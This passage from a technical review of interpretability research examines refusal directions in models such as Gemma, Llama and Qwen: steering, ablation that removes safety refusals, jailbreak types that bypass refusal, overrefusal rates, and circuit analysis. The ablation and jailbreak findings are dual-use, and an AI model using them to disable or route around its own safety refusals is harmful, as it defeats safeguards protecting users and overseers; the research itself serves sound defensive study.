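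A cosine similarity of 0.5 may be weaker evidence that two kinds of refusal are related than it appears, because ten of the 11 directions use benign prompts from one shared pool. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means for two categories and $b$ is the benign mean, the directions are $m_1 - b$ and $m_2 - b$. When the three means are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine similarity is 0.5. Two categories with nothing in common except being different from the benign prompts could produce that value. The similarities well above 0.5 are better evidence of something shared, as are the similarities of 0.61 to 0.72 between XSTest, which has its own benign prompts, and the general safety, hate speech and crime categories.

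Overrefusal has yet another direction. The team contrasted harmless prompts that Gemma refused with harmless prompts that it answered. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual refusal direction, which contrasts refused harmful prompts with answered harmless ones. Both contrasts compare refusals with answers, so the usual direction must depend heavily on how harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. This bears on whether it represents harmfulness or the act of refusing.

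### Nearly the same effect from every direction

The team then added each direction to activations in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen-7B. The 200 test prompts were 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Without steering, a model refuses 50 of each.

At the strengths in the main results, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, whichever direction the team added. Every direction tested can therefore cause refusal. But these figures are weak evidence on whether the directions make the same trade-off between refusal and overrefusal, because any two settings look alike once the model refuses nearly everything.

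Results at lower strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the crime direction made Gemma refuse 98% of harmful requests and 66% of harmless ones. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusal rates of 95% and 38% at that strength, and 100% and 66% at a strength of 60. The two directions seem to produce much the same trade-off, but the second needs about twice the strength, as would a vector that crosses a flat boundary less directly. The trade-off is less certain at the low end, because at a strength of 10 the model refused only 20% to 29% of harmless requests, well below the 50% expected of the unsteered model on these prompts.

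The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B. Adding it left refusal at 50% for harmful requests and 47% for harmless ones, almost the same as without steering. This direction was also the weakest in Llama 3 8B, where refusal was 65% for harmful requests and 70% for harmless ones. So contrasting prompts that a model should decline with prompts it should answer does not always yield a vector that causes refusal.

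The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. A language model judged Gemma's replies to 25 harmful requests for each direction. Under the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma's refusals all cited its nature or its inability to act. Under the general safety direction, they all cited harm, law or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where safety refusals were the most common kind even under the first direction, at 48% in Llama and 64% in Qwen. The subject of the request probably also influences the stated reason, and all the test requests were harmful.

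### What remains after ablation

Nearly every direction can cause refusal, so ablation is a better way to look for differences between categories. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* ablated a direction derived from safety prompts and tested the models on 47 prompts per category that they should refuse. The table shows the share they still refused in eight of the categories.

| Prompts | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-7B |
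|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Need abilities the model lacks | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Safety concerns (CoCoNot) | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| General safety (WildGuardMix) | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |

The team puts the refusal that remains in the non-safety categories at roughly 0.3 to 0.5, and concludes that these refusals depend partly on other directions. The evidence is clearest for Gemma, because the team chose prompts that Gemma refused before ablation. They used the same prompts for Llama and Qwen, so the table does not show how much ablation changed refusal in those models. In Gemma, ablating the safety direction also stopped more than half of the non-safety refusals, so the two kinds of refusal partly overlap.

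A further experiment tested whether a direction from one category could stop refusals in all the others, and mostly it could not. In Gemma, the most effective of the 11 directions stopped only 14% of refusals, and most stopped fewer than 5%. The team reports that a direction built from a mixture of categories stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen, and takes this as a sign of a shared core.

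The detailed results in the appendix weaken that argument. They show that the figure for Qwen comes from a direction from WildGuardMix alone, while the figures for Gemma and Llama come from the best of several specially filtered mixtures. The plain mixtures averaged 46% in Gemma, 38% in Llama and 35% in Qwen. In Gemma, directions from two different selections of WildGuardMix prompts stopped 2% and 76% of refusals. If the choice of prompts within one benchmark matters this much, the failure of a single-category direction is weak evidence that its category has its own mechanism.

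### A shared core of features

The same team used sparse autoencoders to study why different directions have similar effects. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder, called a latent, has its own direction. For each category, the team ranked the latents by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They measured this activity at the last token before the reply.

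Adding the average of just ten latents' directions per category was enough to make Gemma refuse 71% to 100% of harmful requests, depending on the category. Randomly chosen latents had a much weaker effect. To measure overlap, the team compared the top 1,000 of the 16,384 latents for each category. At the middle of the three layers they studied in Gemma, about 890 latents appeared in all 11 lists. Other latents appeared in only a few lists and often matched a subject or a style of refusal, such as legal disclaimers or short replies saying the model does not understand.

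On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of a common core and some specialised features. The steering results fit it well, but the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The last token before the reply is the same for every prompt, so relatively few latents may ever be active there. A list of 1,000 could then include most of them, whether or not they relate to refusal. Overlap among the ten latents the team used for steering would be a stronger test.

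It is also unclear what the shared latents represent. GPT-4 labelled each one from the prompts that activated it most, and the labels changed with the prompts. For example, GPT-4 labelled one latent as detecting requests for missing or external content when it was given prompts from all the categories, but as detecting requests for malware and private information when it was given only prompts about crime.

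### How many directions does steering need?

Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that reliably controls a behaviour. They give each set of $k$ directions a score $S(k)$, the share of replies that change as intended and remain coherent. A behaviour has dimensionality $t$ if the score does not fall as directions are added up to $t$, and then levels off:

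$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t.$$

Both conditions must hold when the directions are added to cause the behaviour and when they are ablated to suppress it.

Wang and colleagues found that one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that further directions added little. This agrees with Arditi and colleagues. It is also compatible with the cones, because many different directions could each be enough on their own. Wang and colleagues make this point too, having found working directions with more than one extraction method.

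For refusal in general, however, even five directions from the contrast between refusing and affirmative replies did not give reliable control. The team tested them on harmful requests, with and without an instruction to refuse, and on harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores for one extraction method levelled off after three directions, but ablation still failed in every test condition.

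Wang and colleagues infer that general refusal has a much richer geometry than safety refusal. However, the failure of five directions doesn't rule out a single direction that works, which a better method might find. By definition, finding one would prove that one is enough. The contrast between replies is a likely source of the failures, since directions derived from it failed even on ordinary harmful requests, which a single direction from another contrast controls easily.

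When a user tells a model to refuse everything, the resulting refusals may also have little in common with other refusals. The model can produce them by following an instruction, as it would if told to answer in French. That would explain why ablating the safety direction left these refusals mostly intact.

### Missing knowledge, ambiguity and harm

Models also refuse when they do not know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these refusals with safety refusals while keeping the subject and wording nearly constant. Each of their 213 sets contains four prompts. For example, one prompt might ask for an invented person's phone number, another for a real private person's, and the other two make similar requests that the model should answer. They used Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version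 of each that they trained further on both kinds of refusal.

Subtracting the matching prompts gives a knowledge direction and a safety direction. At the layer where they agreed most, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part and a specific part, with lengths of 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.32 to 0.39. This split restates the cosine similarity. For any two directions of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$, the part along the line midway between them has length

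$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}},$$

which is 0.92 when $c$ is 0.70. Even two perpendicular directions would have common parts of length 0.71.

Probes trained on the safety prompts classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on the knowledge prompts classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared component. Alternatively, the knowledge probes' cut-off may be in the wrong place for safety prompts. Testing how well each probe ranks the prompts, regardless of the cut-off, would help to separate these explanations.

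They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the model first commits to refusing and later settles on the reasons. In one of the further-trained models, the common direction at the final layer promoted words such as "sorry", while the difference between the two directions separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Steering along the specific parts changed the reasons the model gave, at least in the examples they show. These results are better evidence that refusal has a shared part and a specific part than that the model commits before it specifies, especially since the asymmetry between the probes was already present in early layers.

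*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) studies three reasons for declining: ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflict with human values. The experiments mainly use Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode. The prompts in each pair share a template and differ only in the part that should make the model decline. For example, one prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other asks who wrote an invented novel. Directions from these pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from unrelated sets of prompts, which probably differ in more irrelevant ways.

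The three directions had little in common, with cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 at the layers where each worked best. Yet steering along one direction often affected behavior tied to the others. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the human-values direction, the model invented an actress for a nonexistent film character, where it had previously expressed uncertainty. The effects were uneven. The ambiguity direction, for example, changed how the model handled missing knowledge but not how it handled harmful requests.

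Even perpendicular vectors can cross the same boundary, so these cross-effects do not require the directions to share a component. The directions may still share one, and Itai and colleagues treat the cross-effects as a sign that they do.

The cosine similarity between safety and knowledge refusals is 0.70 to 0.79 in Son and colleagues' study and 0.19 in Itai and colleagues' study. The two studies used different models and different prompts. Son and colleagues matched subject and wording across the two kinds of refusal. Itai and colleagues matched them only within each kind, so their human-values direction comes from instructions and their missing-knowledge direction from factual questions. Results also differ within the same model, Gemma 2 9B, where Son and colleagues obtained 0.71 for their two kinds of refusal and the Qatar team obtained 0.30 between general safety and requests that need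 missing abilities. The cosine similarity between two kinds of refusal therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

### One sum or separate triggers?

The studies largely agree that one well-chosen direction can control refusal of harmful requests and that many different directions can do so. They disagree about how the model itself arrives at a refusal. At one extreme, it adds up all its reasons for refusing and compares the total with a threshold. At the other, each reason has its own threshold, and any reason that passes its threshold can trigger a refusal. Son and colleagues describe a shared commitment, which is close to the first extreme, while Wollschläger and colleagues describe independent mechanisms, which are closer to the second.

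The predictions of the two pictures differ for prompts that give the model two reasons to refuse. Suppose that either reason causes refusal on its own once it reaches a strength of 4. A prompt with 2.5 of each should be refused if the model adds them, because the total is 5, but answered if the thresholds are separate, because neither reaches 4. In the formula that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used for mixed pushes, addition corresponds to $p = 1$ and separate thresholds to a very large $p$.

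The cones are weak evidence for addition, since mixtures of their directions also caused refusal. But Wollschläger and colleagues trained the cones to have this property, and a strong enough push along a mixture would cross separate thresholds as well. A better test would be to take directions for two distinct reasons for refusal, such as harm and missing knowledge, measure the smallest push along each that makes the model refuse a given prompt, and then apply half of each push together.

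## Does the refusal direction represent harmfulness or the act of refusing?

The refusal direction seems to represent both harmfulness and the act of refusing, in proportions that vary with the layer and with the prompts used to compute it. Comparing harmful with harmless requests cannot separate the two, because the model refuses the harmful ones and answers the harmless ones except when it makes a mistake.

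The distinction matters when fixing a model that answers harmful requests. If the model failed to recognize the harm, it needs more or better safety data. If it recognized the harm and answered anyway, the fault lies in how it uses that judgement. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot distinguish between these two faults.

### Reading the prompt at two tokens

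Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, where the chat template ends and the reply begins. At each token they located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's errors were closer to. A harmful request that the model answered should lie near the refused harmful requests if the activations reflect harmfulness, and near the answered harmless ones if the activations reflect the model's behaviour. The predictions are reversed for a harmless request that the model refused.

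At the last token of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered still lay closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to other harmless ones. At the last token of the prompt, the reverse was true in both cases, so the activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse.

The harmful requests that a model answers are probably milder than those it refuses. Mildness would move their activations towards the harmless cluster, but at the last token of the request they stayed on the harmful side. Mildness alone therefore doesn't explain the pattern.

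Similarly, activations at the end of jailbreak prompts tended to be closer to the cluster of answered prompts, but the harmfulness reading stayed high for some kinds of jailbreak. Further training that made models accept harmful requests also left that reading largely unchanged.

### The reply inversion task

The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction when taken at the last token of the request, and a refusal direction when taken at the last token of the whole prompt. The two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either one makes Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't show that the directions do different things.

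Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion task so that the two directions would push the model towards opposite words. They restate a request, such as one for help making a cake, as something a user wants. They ask "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pairing, in which a harmful request gets a negative reply and a harmless one gets an agreeable reply. They then steer the model and record which word it gives.

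| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (added) | "No" (added) |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (subtracted) | "No" (added) |

Adding the harmfulness direction made the model say that harmless requests could cause harm, but adding the refusal direction mostly left its answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing that judgement.

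A reader on LessWrong objected that "No" is an answer to the question here, not a refusal. A model that was really refusing would decline to discuss the request at all. If the refusal direction yields a plain "No", it may not mediate refusal in the full sense. Zhao and colleagues themselves say only that the direction triggers tokens that "have the meaning of refusal", which is a shallower effect than a decision to decline.

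That description also weakens half of their conclusion. Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". If that "No" reflected the model's judgement, a push towards refusal would have made the bomb seem harmless to it. More likely, the vector just made "No" more probable. If so, the "No" for the cake request is weak evidence of the model's judgement, because the same push would have hidden a change to "Certainly".

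The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because a vector that only promoted refusal words would have left "No" in place, but this one changed the answer. A fairer test of the refusal direction would use neutral letters as the two answers and swap their meanings in half the trials.

### Punctuation, vocabulary and grammar

The harmfulness direction might still track something that is only correlated with harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction in the same way for one-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, which token came last in the request explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the projections onto the direction. Of the instructions used to compute the direction, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word, compared with 19% of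 the harmless ones. The direction may therefore have been tracking whether a request ended in punctuation.

This could also affect the cluster test. If the harmful requests that a model answers end in the same way as those it refuses, the two groups could cluster together just because of their endings. But punctuation doesn't fully explain the small models' readings. After Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each last token, the readings of models pretrained on the same data with different random seeds still had a correlation of 0.74 in most cases. A punctuation detector also wouldn't explain why adding the vector changes "No" to "Certainly".

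A direction may also separate harmful from harmless prompts by their vocabulary rather than their meaning. Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 checkpoints (saved stages of training) of Olmo 3 7B by contrasting seven categories of harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, the directions already separated new prompts from the same sources with an AUROC of about 0.9. A model with nearly random parameters has no concept of harm, but it does give different words different activations. When a language model reworded the test prompts, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded prompts recovered later in training, which is better evidence that the model learned something about meaning.

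The directions for the seven kinds of harm never merged into one. Those for violence, financial crime and drugs stayed fairly close together, while the privacy direction remained the furthest from the rest. This separation is probably real, because all seven directions use the same harmless prompts, which tends to make them look more alike. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction may therefore be an average over several kinds of harm.

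In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show that such readings can fail badly on new data. They trained a probe on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It correctly classified 99.5% of held-out prompts from its training datasets, but only 29% and 42% of the prompts in two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of AdvBench requests but keep the phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe trained on the original requests classified only 21% of these as harmless. After GPT-4o reworded them, the probe classified 96% as harmless, so it had evidently learned how harmful requests are phrased.

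Some critics go further and argue that the refusal direction represents grammar rather than danger. Harmful test prompts are mostly commands, and refusals differ in style from helpful replies. Changing "bomb" to "candle" in both a command and a plain statement helps separate the effects of grammar and harmfulness. In informal tests of this kind, using a direction built from stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", grammar changed the projection far more than the harmful word did.

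Grammar plausibly contaminates these directions, but that doesn't make danger irrelevant. Stock phrases of refusal and agreement differ in style, so we should expect a direction built from them to pick up style. Arditi and colleagues extracted a different direction, from requests, and tested it by adding and ablating it. Users mostly phrase their requests as commands or questions, and among prompts with the same grammar, a small difference in content can still determine which ones the model refuses.

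### A detector built on the harmfulness reading

If the harmfulness reading were only a shortcut, it should fail on disguised harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues tested this with Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster it falls into. They compared it with the safety judge Llama Guard 3 8B on harmful prompts that had got past the model under study. Among prompts that used persuasion techniques on Qwen2, Latent Guard classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On the other kinds of jailbreak, Latent Guard performed comparably or better.

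Qwen2 had answered all these prompts, so a detector that relied on signs that the model was about to refuse should have missed most of them. The model therefore still carried information about harm when it did not refuse. Latent Guard was also good at recognising overrefused requests as harmless, so it did not score well on harmful prompts simply by flagging everything. However, it missed a quarter of the persuasion prompts, and the failures in *False Sense of Security* are a reason to test it on more unfamiliar data before relying on it.

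### Harm and refusal during the reply

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the harmfulness and refusal directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and into its replies. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Layer 12 is within the range of depths from which Arditi and colleagues chose their refusal vectors, so a typical refusal vector may contain a large component of the harmfulness direction. This helps explain why the refusal direction is hard to interpret.

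Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from replies, averaging activations over the first 32 tokens. They got the harmfulness direction by contrasting harmful replies with harmless ones, and the refusal direction by contrasting refusals with harmful replies. At layer 27, each direction was similar to the corresponding one from the prompt, and the harmfulness and refusal directions were still nearly perpendicular to each other.

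They then measured three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27. Prompts that asked the model to adopt a persona had a high harmfulness reading and a low refusal reading. Reworded requests had a low harmfulness reading and a high refusal reading, and requests disguised as code were low on both. The reworded requests are hard to reconcile with the view that the refusal direction represents the model's decision, because the model answered them despite the high refusal reading.

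While the model was writing its reply, the harmfulness reading was high for both the persona prompts and the reworded requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detects harmful content as it produces it, even if it did not detect harm in the request. But the direction comes from contrasting harmful text with harmless text, so a high reading could just reflect the topic of the text the model has already written.

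HARC, their training method, tries to make the two readings rise together. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding value for refusal at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

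which disappears once both values reach a margin $m$. For harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of either. It applies the same penalties to the replies. The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data, using the average attack success rate over four kinds of jailbreak and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Overrefusal |
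|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusal training | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3% | 2.6% |

These large improvements are what one would expect if jailbreaks exploit a gap between judging harmfulness and refusing. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the coupling, because HARC also includes a term that keeps the model's replies to harmless prompts close to the original ones. Ordinary refusal training lacked this term, which alone might account for much of the lower overrefusal.

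In Llama-3.1-8B, HARC reduced the success rate of the disguised-code attack only from 35% to 29%. The attack's prompts produced little activation along either direction, so the training had little harmfulness signal to connect to refusal.

### What else the refusal direction carries

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested what else the direction changes when the decision to refuse stays the same. They gave Gemma 2 9B ten requests that it already refused for reasons unrelated to harm, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. They added the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and neutral prompts at the last token before the reply. The model still refused at least 80% of the time, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was about 1 to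 2.

So steering with the direction can produce a reason for refusing as well as the refusal. In a related experiment, Khindkar and Povarova amplified the sparse-autoencoder features most active on harmful prompts while the model answered ordinary questions. One reply called learning a language a "potentially dangerous endeavor". The steering could have changed the model's judgement, or it could have made the model apply the usual vocabulary of safety refusals to an unrelated subject. Applying the reply inversion task to the same vector might help distinguish these explanations.

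Other results suggest that activations at the end of the prompt encode more than whether the model will refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a probe on the activation at the prompt's last token to distinguish ten kinds of harm, using only harmful prompts. The probe's average AUROC was 0.94 at the best layer and 0.90 at the first, where it was probably relying on vocabulary. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), a refusal direction from layer 11 cleanly separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones, but harmless prompts that the model refused overlapped with those it answered. If the activations at that layer reflected only the coming refusal, these overrefused prompts should have grouped with the refused harmful ones.

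### One boundary or two?

The evidence favours two boundaries, one for judging the request and one for acting on it. If both are flat, they are

$$w_{\text{harm}}^\top h_{\text{request}} + b_{\text{harm}} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{ref}}^\top h_{\text{prompt}} + b_{\text{ref}} = 0,$$

where $h_{\text{request}}$ and $h_{\text{prompt}}$ are the activations at the two tokens that Zhao and colleagues compared. Only the refusal boundary is a safety decision boundary. A prompt can lie on the harmful side of one and the answering side of the other, as some jailbreaks seem to, or on the harmless side and the refusing side, as many overrefused requests do.

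Outside Zhao and colleagues' own models, the clearest case of harmfulness and refusal diverging is Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) examines why such models refuse a harmful request in English but may answer it in another language. The harmfulness directions for English and the five Indian languages tested were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of about 0.9, so the model detected harm in all of them. But the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer.

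The two boundaries are still connected. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harmfulness direction at every step of the reply, Sarvam-30B refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. A random vector of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases. A stronger sense of harm can therefore tip the model into refusing. (The refusal direction from the model's output had little effect, though they tried it on very few prompts.)

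Maruyama and Pace got Olmo 3 7B to refuse nearly everything by adding a harmfulness direction, but subtracting it reduced refusals only modestly from a baseline of about 32%. They suggest that harmfulness is one of several contributors to refusal. Their steering may also have removed only part of the model's representation of harmfulness, since the seven harm categories had different directions.

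With separate boundaries for harmfulness and refusal, the meaning of the steering strength needed to produce a refusal depends on the direction used. Along the harmfulness direction, it measures how much more harmful a request would have to seem before the model refused it, while along a pure refusal direction it would measure how close the model is to refusing without any change in its judgement of the request. Most published refusal vectors come from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, so they measure a mixture of the two.

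## At which tokens, layers and components does the model settle on refusal?

Researchers can find the layers where refusal is easiest to read from activations, the layer where a steering vector has the most effect, and the components that carry the vector's effect to the output. These are often in different parts of the network, and none of them is necessarily where the model settles on refusal. In models that reason before they answer, the decision may form gradually as they write.

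### Where refusal can be read

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, measured how closely each layer of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an 80-billion-parameter reasoning model, tracks its refusals. A second model judged its answers, giving each prompt a refusal score $c(x)$ from −1 (compliance) to 1 (refusal). For each layer $\ell$, they projected the activation just before the reply onto that layer's steering vector $v_\ell$ and computed the correlation with the score:

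$$r_\ell = \mathrm{corr}\left(v_\ell^\top h_\ell(x),\; c(x)\right).$$

The correlation peaked at 0.835, at layer 42. From this García-Ferrero and colleagues conclude that refusal mechanisms operate mainly in the deeper layers.

A correlation with refusal cannot establish which layer settles it, because later layers inherit and can amplify what earlier ones wrote. Suppose a model refuses half of all prompts, and layer 20 determines whether it refuses by writing +1 or −1 along some direction. If unrelated content adds noise with a standard deviation of 1, the projection onto that direction has a correlation of 0.71 with refusal. If later layers triple the signal but not the noise, the correlation rises to 0.95. The correlation would then peak in a late layer, even though layer 20 determined the outcome.

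The subject of the prompts may also contribute to the correlation. Most of the refused prompts were sensitive questions about Chinese politics, while the answered prompts included maths, code and ordinary conversation, so a direction that tracked politics would also correlate with refusal.

Another way to read a layer is the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation into token predictions as if it came from the last layer. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* applied it to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. "Sorry" was the top prediction in none of them at layer 18, in 14 by layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The paper warns that this shows when a word becomes the top prediction, not where the model decides. In the paper's illustrated examples, "sorry" is the third token of the reply, so the model had already begun its apology.

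### Where steering works best

A steering vector works best at a layer late enough for the model to have computed the relevant direction and early enough for later layers to act on it. The search procedure also affects which layer is chosen. Cheng and colleagues, like Arditi and colleagues, exclude the last fifth of the layers from the search. They chose layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 in Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 in Qwen3-8B.

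The best layer for steering may not be the one where refusal is easiest to detect. In the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, García-Ferrero and colleagues found that effective control required small interventions at several layers, even though one layer had the highest correlation. The model may also have settled on an answer before the steering layer, so that the vector overrides a decision already made.

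### Activation patching

Cheng and colleagues used activation patching to find the components that produce the effect. This involves running a model twice under different conditions, copying one internal value from one run into the other, and measuring how much the output changes. If the output moves closer to that of the run the value came from, the value helps cause the difference between the two outputs.

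They treat the model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component $u$ to the input of a later component $v$. The importance of a connection is

$$\mathrm{IE}(u,v) = m(\text{unsteered run with } u \to v \text{ patched}) - m(\text{unsteered run}),$$

where IE stands for indirect effect and $m$ measures how far the output favours the steered reply. Qwen3-8B has 195,865 such connections from the steering layer onwards, and patching each one separately on every prompt would take too long.

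Cheng and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients. The estimate multiplies the change in $u$ by the slope of $m$ with respect to $v$, averaged over ten steering strengths between zero and full strength:

$$\mathrm{IE}(u,v) \approx (u - u^*)^\top \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\text{strength } i}.$$

Here $u$ is the component's output with steering and $u^*$ its output without.

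The averaging matters because the response to steering can be flat in some places and steep in others. Suppose $m$ stays at zero until an input reaches 1, then rises by one for each further unit, and steering moves the input from 0 to 2. The true effect is 1. Using only the slope at the start, which is 0, gives an estimate of 0, while using only the slope at the end, which is 1, gives an estimate of 2. If the slope is averaged over ten evenly spaced points, five lie on the flat part and five on the rising part, so the average is one-half. Multiplying this by the input change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1.

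Earlier work with this method mostly compared two prompts and looked at one predicted token. Cheng and colleagues instead compare the same prompt with and without steering, and extend the method to whole replies. They feed the model the text of the steered reply and ask at each position which token it would choose next with steering ($y$) and without ($y^*$). The measure is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens:

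$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y^*).$$

They skip positions where the two choices agree and average over the remaining positions in all replies. They also repeat the procedure using the text of the unsteered replies.

Testing only the first token would miss any effect steering has later in the reply, but averaging over the whole reply gives most of the weight to those later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, 99 induced refusals supplied 9,724 tokens, about 98 per reply, so the resulting map shows more about how steering keeps a refusal going than how it starts one. The opening counts for more in Llama 3.2 3B, where each reply supplied about 11 tokens on average.

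### The circuit that carries steering

A circuit is a subset of connections that produces a particular behaviour. Cheng and colleagues built circuits from the most important connections, steered the model while holding every other connection at its unsteered value, and calculated how much of the effect remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

$C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the whole steered model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with no steered connections. A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the full effect.

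About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of it.

| Model | Connections considered | Connections needed for 85% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The connections outside the circuit recovered almost nothing by themselves. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large also did poorly. So steering works through a limited part of the network, although its 16,100 connections are far too many to inspect one by one. Vectors extracted by different methods worked through largely the same circuit.

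The 85% figure might be lower on new prompts, because Cheng and colleagues used replies from the same two sets of prompts to find the circuits and to test them. Faithfulness measures token preferences along a fixed text, so a model with only the circuit active might still write a different reply when generating freely.

The circuit also cannot contain anything from before the steering layer, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical up to that point. If the model normally recognises harm and begins to turn towards refusal in earlier layers, this method will not detect it.

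### Where attention looks and what it copies

Attention consists of many units called heads, and each head has two jobs. Its QK circuit (for query and key) chooses which earlier tokens to look at, and its OV circuit (for output and value) determines what to copy from them. Ignoring some rescaling, a head adds

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, h_j W_{OV}$$

to the activation of token $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$ come from the QK circuit and say how much token $i$ looks at token $j$, and the matrix $W_{OV}$ transforms the information copied.

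Cheng and colleagues tested the two jobs separately by holding one at its unsteered values while the steered model generated text. They also removed only the vector's direct effect on what heads copy, leaving its effects through earlier components, and did the same for the MLPs. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that the models still answered when steered to refuse, so a low figure means that steering still worked.

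| Steering effect removed | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Where heads look (QK) | 3% | 14% | 7% |
| What heads copy (OV) | 57% | 99% | 49% |
| Direct effect on what heads copy | 35% | 89% | 19% |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 29% | 53% | 62% |

Cheng and colleagues ran the same tests on vectors that suppress refusal. On average across both kinds of steering and all three models, freezing QK lowered the success rate by 8.83 percentage points, and freezing OV lowered it by 64 points. Removing the direct effect of the copied content lowered it by 47 points, and removing the direct effect of the MLPs lowered it by 45 points. Steering therefore works mainly by changing the information that heads pass on, with a large contribution from MLPs.

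This does not mean that the QK circuit is unimportant when a model refuses without steering. The small effect may follow partly from adding the same vector $s$ to every token. At a strength of 1, and again ignoring rescaling, the score that decides how much token $i$ looks at token $j$ becomes

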